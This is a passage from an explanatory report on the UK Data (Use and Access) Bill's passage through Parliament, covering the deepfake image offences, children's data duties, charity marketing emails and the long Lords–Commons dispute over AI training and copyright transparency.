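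Ministers had planned to create the offence in a later crime and policing bill, but on 28 January Ponsonby told the Lords that they would use the data bill instead. His first draft, reproduced in Parallel Parliament, required proof that the person making the image meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or was acting for someone's sexual gratification. He said he did not intend to put that draft into the bill and promised a new version for third reading that would be closer to Owen's approach.

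Under the version that peers debated on 5 February, it would be an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. But the government's version allowed a defence of "reasonable excuse", and the only penalty was a fine. Church in Parliament records that peers voted by 318 to 130 to remove the defence and by 302 to 132 to allow prison sentences.

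Ponsonby gave way on one point that day, accepting Owen's amendment making it an offence to ask someone else to create such an image. Campaigners had warned that people in Britain could otherwise get someone overseas to do it, The Northern Times reported. Ponsonby said the reasonable excuse defence was necessary to keep the offence proportionate.

The government later accepted prison sentences but kept the defence. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer warned that the defence "might drive a coach and horses through the protection". Owen settled for requiring ministers to review how the defence works and lay a report before Parliament. The government supported her amendments, and on 14 May a minister asked the Commons to accept them, according to Westminster Brief.

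The Act makes it an offence to create these images or to request them, and both offences took effect in February 2026. Owen got most of what she wanted, sooner than the government had planned. Jones had made the original promise, but it was Ponsonby who, six weeks later, announced the decision to act in this bill.

### Children's data

Kidron wanted every organisation that handled children's data to protect it to a higher standard. Vallance said this would burden small firms that could not tell which of their records belonged to children. He offered smaller changes that would require the regulator, and ministers using one of their powers under the bill, to consider that children "merit specific protection". Kidron had complained in committee that the bill left those words out.

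Vallance also said he was open to a duty aimed at online services. Kidron wanted a firm promise, because third reading is normally only for tidying up and peers could not return to the question then unless the minister agreed. Vallance, who was leading on legislation for the first time, initially said he was happy to work on it with her. Lord Stevenson, from Vallance's own side, had to explain what the minister needed to say. Vallance then agreed that Kidron could bring an amendment, though he would not promise a government amendment.

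The government did bring its own amendment, and Kidron signed it. Online services that children are likely to use, such as social media and streaming sites, must now consider how best to protect and support children when deciding how to handle personal data. They must also allow for children's different needs at different ages. The ICO already had a code on designing services for children, and Vallance said the amendment would put a clear legal duty on firms that had treated the code as optional. Peers agreed to it without a vote.

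Vallance also promised that the government would require the ICO to write two new codes of practice, one on AI and automated decisions and one on technology used in schools. Kidron said campaigners had been fighting for the schools code since 2018. Clement-Jones, who had called the clause on automated decisions "probably the weakest link in the Bill", thought the AI code would go a considerable way towards fixing it. Both promises depended on later regulations.

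### Charities' marketing emails

Businesses could already email existing customers about similar products without asking for consent, as long as the customers could easily opt out, but charities had no equivalent exemption. Clement-Jones raised this in committee, and charities also lobbied the government directly. On 21 January Vallance proposed an amendment to give charities an equivalent exemption.

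A charity may now send marketing emails to people who have supported its cause or expressed an interest in it. The emails must serve only its charitable purposes, and people must have a simple way to refuse when they give their details and in every later message. Clement-Jones had tabled a similar amendment, which officials studied while writing the government's version. That version used the definitions in charity law to limit who could rely on it.

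### What happened to promises made in committee

Several of Jones's December assurances came up again in January. She had said that more records of the government's algorithms would soon appear, and departments published 14 the next day. She had also promised next steps on the courts' presumption that computer evidence is reliable, which had helped to convict innocent sub-postmasters in the Post Office Horizon scandal. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on 21 January, though Kidron thought it too narrow.

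Vallance also told Kidron that companies were unlikely to gain legal privilege over safety data, and so hide it from researchers, by routinely copying in a lawyer. Jones had promised that the government would brief a parliamentary security committee in the new year on the risks of misuse of genetic data, but by 28 January it had not yet done so.

| Matter | Lords' change | Commons' response | Final result |
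|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Public interest test (258–138), then a tighter definition | Removed the first, rejected the second (304–68) | Government's definition |
| Trust framework | None: amendment lost (87–157) | None needed | No duty to lay it before Parliament |
| Accuracy of public records | Checks on public bodies (205–159) and data dictionary (120–105), both narrowed to sex data in May (200–183 and 164–152) | Removed the originals, then insisted (371–98 and 366–98) | Not in the Act |
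| Asset register security | Cybersecurity guidance (186–162) | Removed it, then accepted government wording | Broader duty to give guidance |
| Sexually explicit deepfakes | Prison sentences (302–132), no reasonable excuse defence (318–130) | Accepted prison, restored the defence | Offences in force, with a review of the defence |
| Children's data | Government amendment, no vote | Accepted | Duty on online services |
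| Charity emails | Government amendment | Accepted | Emails allowed with an opt-out |

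## How did AI and copyright delay the bill, and how did she get it through?

AI companies train their systems on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it copied from the web. In Britain, anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. But owners rarely know that a developer has copied their work, and if the copying happens abroad, British law may not apply.

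At second reading, Jones promised Lord Stevenson details in due course. Baroness Kidron then said the ICO had suggested that companies collecting material from websites should tell the owners, but that the owners had no idea it was happening and there was no mechanism for telling them (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

A government consultation paper published on 17 December 2024, the day before the Grand Committee finished, set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, let AI developers copy freely, or let them copy unless the owner opted out. Ministers said they preferred the opt-out, combined with more openness about training material. This would have left it to owners to object, whereas existing law requires developers to ask permission before copying.

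### The January defeat

Kidron used the data bill to press for disclosure and enforcement instead. Peers passed her first amendments on 28 January 2025 by 145 votes to 126, Press Gazette reported. They would have applied British copyright law to AI companies wherever they were based. They would also have required the companies to identify their web crawlers (programs that collect material from websites) and let copyright owners find out when, where and how their work was used. According to HSF Kramer's *Data Use and Access Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025), ministers would have had six months to make the regulations.

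Lord Vallance answered for the government. In a later debate at the same sitting, he rejected a proposed review of large language models, arguing that it would prejudge the consultation. Jones used the same argument until June.

The Commons removed Kidron's clauses and added two duties to report on copyright and AI within 12 months. On 7 May it also added copyright and AI to the bill's long title, the formal statement of what a bill covers, as TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, proposed the change, which was slightly at odds with the argument Jones was about to make, that this was the wrong bill for copyright.

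### 12 May: disclosure of every work

Kidron came back with a new clause, set out in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason*. Ministers would have 12 months to draft regulations covering any company that offered an AI model to a significant number of British users or aimed it at the British market. The company would have to publish information about its training data and give copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs that it had used. It would also have to name each of its bots and state who was responsible for it and what it was for. The regulations would have to provide for enforcement through the bill's smart data powers, which include fines.

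Jones began by saying that the bill changed no copyright law, introduced no opt-out and gave ministers no power to create one. She was right, and this answered critics who said the bill was stripping creators of their rights, but not Kidron, who complained that copyright owners could not enforce the rights they already had.

Jones also said that the consultation had drawn about 11,500 responses, which officials were still analysing, and that the government would decide on the evidence "rather than any preferred option". Her stronger objections were practical. She said that much of the material on the internet has no clear label showing who owns it, so developers might be unable to list individual works. She also said that no existing regulator had the skills or money to enforce the rules, and that nobody had assessed their cost, which might deter British start-ups. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center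 for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further, arguing in Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models* that the amendment would limit access to data and so defeat the purpose of the bill.

Jones agreed that developers should be more open about what they used and that creators should be paid. She said the main problem was enforcing the existing law. She and Kidron therefore disagreed mostly about timing and whether disclosure could come before everything else.

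Peers backed Kidron by 272 votes to 125, according to Complete Music Update (2025). Two days later the Commons rejected the clause because it "would involve charges on public funds". This ground, known as financial privilege, rests on the Commons' control of taxes and spending. When MPs use it to reject an amendment, they give no other reason, and by convention the Lords do not insist on the amendment, though they can propose something different.

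MPs were free to agree to the clause despite financial privilege. The Chair told them that if they did, the Commons would record that it had waived its privilege, as Westminster Brief shows. But because of the procedure, the Lords received only one sentence about money in reply to their detailed scheme. Lord Parkinson, a Conservative, later accused the government of hiding behind process.

### 19 May: regulations after the report

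Kidron's next version dealt with several of Jones's objections. It dropped the list of bots and the mechanism for finding every individual work, but companies would still have to give owners enough information to identify the use of their works and how the company had obtained them. It let ministers decide how to enforce the rules. Draft regulations would be due six months after the government published its own report on copyright and AI.

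Jones welcomed the change on enforcement but still called the amendment "piecemeal". In the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she said that ministers had to consider transparency together with licensing, payment and technical tools, and that settling one issue first would limit their choices on the others. She also pointed out that the regulations could be 18 months away, so Kidron's amendment would not be an instant solution either.

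The second point was true, but it weakened her main argument. Kidron was now willing to wait for the report, so ministers would have had the evidence before they wrote the rules. The amendment would still have committed them to a disclosure duty whatever the evidence showed. Yet Jones had said that ministers would prioritise transparency, and she agreed with peers that without it the rest was "worth nothing".

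Kidron replied that the law was unenforceable "because what you cannot see you cannot enforce". She said no minister had given a timetable, and that the creative industries would be in tatters by the time the government acted. Her prediction is hard to test, but her point about enforcement holds, because nothing Jones offered would have let copyright owners find out which companies had copied their work before the government acted.

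They also argued over whether they had talked enough. Jones said Kidron had not accepted an invitation to discuss the new wording. Kidron said she had been unable to make one time, and that other ministers, including the Secretary of State, had known where to find her.

Lord Knight, a fellow Labour peer, thought the bill did creators no active harm. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the trouble was that the consultation "preferred the wrong option", so the sector no longer believed anything ministers said. That distrust helps explain why even Jones's accurate assurances had so little effect.

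Peers voted for the amendment by 289 (corrected from 287) to 118. The other disputes were settled the same day, so copyright was the only issue holding up the bill for the next 23 days.

### 2 June: three commitments and a draft bill

The Commons rejected the amendment on 22 May, again on grounds of public money. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, moved the rejection himself, as Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. Jones told peers that Kyle regretted how the consultation and the bill had collided. She said the government had appeared to take a side too early by naming a preferred option.

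She then made three new commitments. The report would also cover AI models trained overseas and how to enforce the rules. The government would publish the report and an economic impact assessment within nine months of Royal Assent instead of 12. If they weren't ready after six months, Kyle would report to Parliament on progress.

Kidron had by now reduced her demand again. She now wanted the Secretary of State to tell the Commons, within three months of the report, how much copyright infringement there was, what it cost and whether existing powers were adequate. On the same day, the government would have to publish a draft bill, for parliamentary committees to examine, that required AI companies to disclose the works they used.

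Jones objected that this fixed the outcome in advance. She asked what peers would say to the 11,500 people who had responded to the consultation. Kidron replied that most of them would be very happy if the government acted now. Jones was right that the amendment dictated part of the draft bill's contents. But ministers could have revised a draft bill after scrutiny, or never introduced it, so the amendment would have bound them much less than the regulations peers had voted for in May.

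Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked why the government had sent the bill back without any proposal of its own. Jones said the three commitments were the compromise. Kidron said she was hearing of them for the first time. She called them welcome but said they "do not add up to a real change", according to Parallel Parliament. The shorter deadline and the added subjects improved the government's plan, and Jones acknowledged that both subjects came from Kidron's original amendment. But the commitments imposed no duty on AI companies. Kidron won again, by 242 votes to 116.

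### 4 June: was the bill about to collapse?

On 3 June the Commons rejected the draft-bill amendment too, this time on its merits. MPs said the extra statement was unnecessary and that three months was not an appropriate deadline for draft legislation. Because MPs had not relied on financial privilege, the Lords were freer to insist on the same amendment, and Kidron asked them to do so the next day.

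Jones offered amendments that put her three commitments into the bill. She also warned peers that if they insisted on their changes, they would be contemplating "the unprecedented: trying to collapse a Bill" that did nothing to weaken copyright. She listed what they might lose, including the deepfake offences, smart data schemes and the measures to help bereaved parents.

Kidron said this was wrong. The Lords would be insisting on an amendment for the first time in the dispute. The Commons could then accept it, propose an alternative, or insist on rejecting it, and only the last would bring down the bill. She promised to accept the Commons' decision, and said parliamentary officials had confirmed that her motion could not bring down the bill. She particularly resented the reference to bereaved parents, because she had campaigned for those measures herself.

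Lord Russell, a crossbencher, said that 14 bills starting in the Lords since 1997 had gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong. These precedents answered any suggestion that a long disagreement was improper, but Jones had been talking about bringing a bill down. When Lord Wallace, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness O'Loan, a crossbencher, asked her to confirm that the vote would not itself end the bill, she spoke of the primacy of the Commons and said there was "a danger" of collapse if the Lords carried on.

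The bill was in some danger, since the Commons could not override the Lords on it. According to Jones, Kidron had also written to peers that if they insisted on the amendment, the government would have to accept it or let the bill fall, so the threat of losing the bill was part of Kidron's leverage. But the government controlled the Commons and could avoid a collapse by offering an alternative. Jones's warning overstated what a single vote could do and left out the government's part in deciding what happened next.

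Lord Pannick, a crossbencher, asked how much weight ministers had given to the concerns of the US government, which was pressing other countries not to tighten rules on American technology companies. Jones replied that the US trade deal contained no side deals, which answered a question Lord Dobbs had asked two days earlier but not Pannick's.

Her arguments persuaded at least one critic, Knight, who voted with the government on the issue for the first time because the bill was close to being lost, the Commons had made its view clear and ministers had moved a little. He said the government had dealt with copyright "appallingly" but did not blame Jones, "because some things are out of her hands", according to Parallel Parliament. Peers still voted to insist, by 221 to 116.

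### 11 June: how it ended

The Commons offered an alternative, as Kidron had said it could, but its amendments were the same ones Jones had tabled on 4 June. The Lords therefore gained nothing new in the text by insisting, though ministers did add a cross-party working group of parliamentarians. Bryant told MPs that the government had heard the Lords and was "answering them", according to Westminster Brief. Kidron told peers it was disrespectful to bring back amendments they had already rejected.

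She kept her promise not to press the matter again. Lord Berkeley, a crossbencher and composer, instead proposed amending the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. AI companies would have had to state publicly which protected works they used and how they had obtained them, except where they had agreed a licence with the owner. That would have given companies a reason to buy licences. Berkeley argued that the Commons could not object on grounds of public money, because owners would enforce the duty in court.

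Forsyth asked why ministers would not at least take a power to make regulations later, since they would not have to use it. Jones said "the powers we already have are sufficient". She did not say which powers she meant, and if they were sufficient, it is hard to see why the government had spent weeks talking about future legislation.

Berkeley withdrew his amendment without a vote. He said the Lords had made their point and that he did not want to put torn Labour peers through it again. According to Westminster Brief, the government's Chief Whip complained that peers had by then spent nine and a half hours on the last four rounds of ping-pong, out of nearly 44 hours on the whole bill.

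Jones had lost all four votes on copyright during ping-pong, but the bill passed because her opponents would not risk destroying it. Viscount Camrose had been saying since 19 May that the Conservatives agreed with Kidron but would not keep resisting the elected House. Kidron's majority fell from 171 on 19 May to 126 on 2 June and 105 on 4 June, while the government's vote barely changed.

### What the Act requires

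The final terms put three duties on the Secretary of State. The time runs from Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

| Duty | What it must cover | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Progress statement | How far work on the other two documents has got; not needed if both are already out | Six months (18 December 2025) |
| Economic impact assessment | The effect of each of the consultation's four options on copyright owners and on those who develop or use AI, including individuals and smaller businesses | Nine months, cut from 12 (18 March 2026) |
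| Report on the use of copyright works | Proposals on technical standards, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, including for AI systems developed abroad | Nine months, cut from 12 (18 March 2026) |

The report must therefore contain proposals on disclosure, the subject Kidron cared about most. But the terms do not require ministers to carry out the proposals or AI companies to disclose anything.

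Jones's speeches differed on whether ministers were promising to legislate. On 19 May she said the government would "legislate properly". On 2 June she told peers that Kyle proposed to table legislation as soon as possible, and she described the government's plan as consulting properly and "then bringing forward legislation", a phrase she repeated on 4 June. A week later, with the bill about to pass, she said that officials had to analyse the responses "before we consider bringing forward legislative change", according to Parallel Parliament. Peers had good reason to take the earlier speeches as a promise, but she never gave a date for legislation, and the amendments she asked them to accept did not require the government to legislate.
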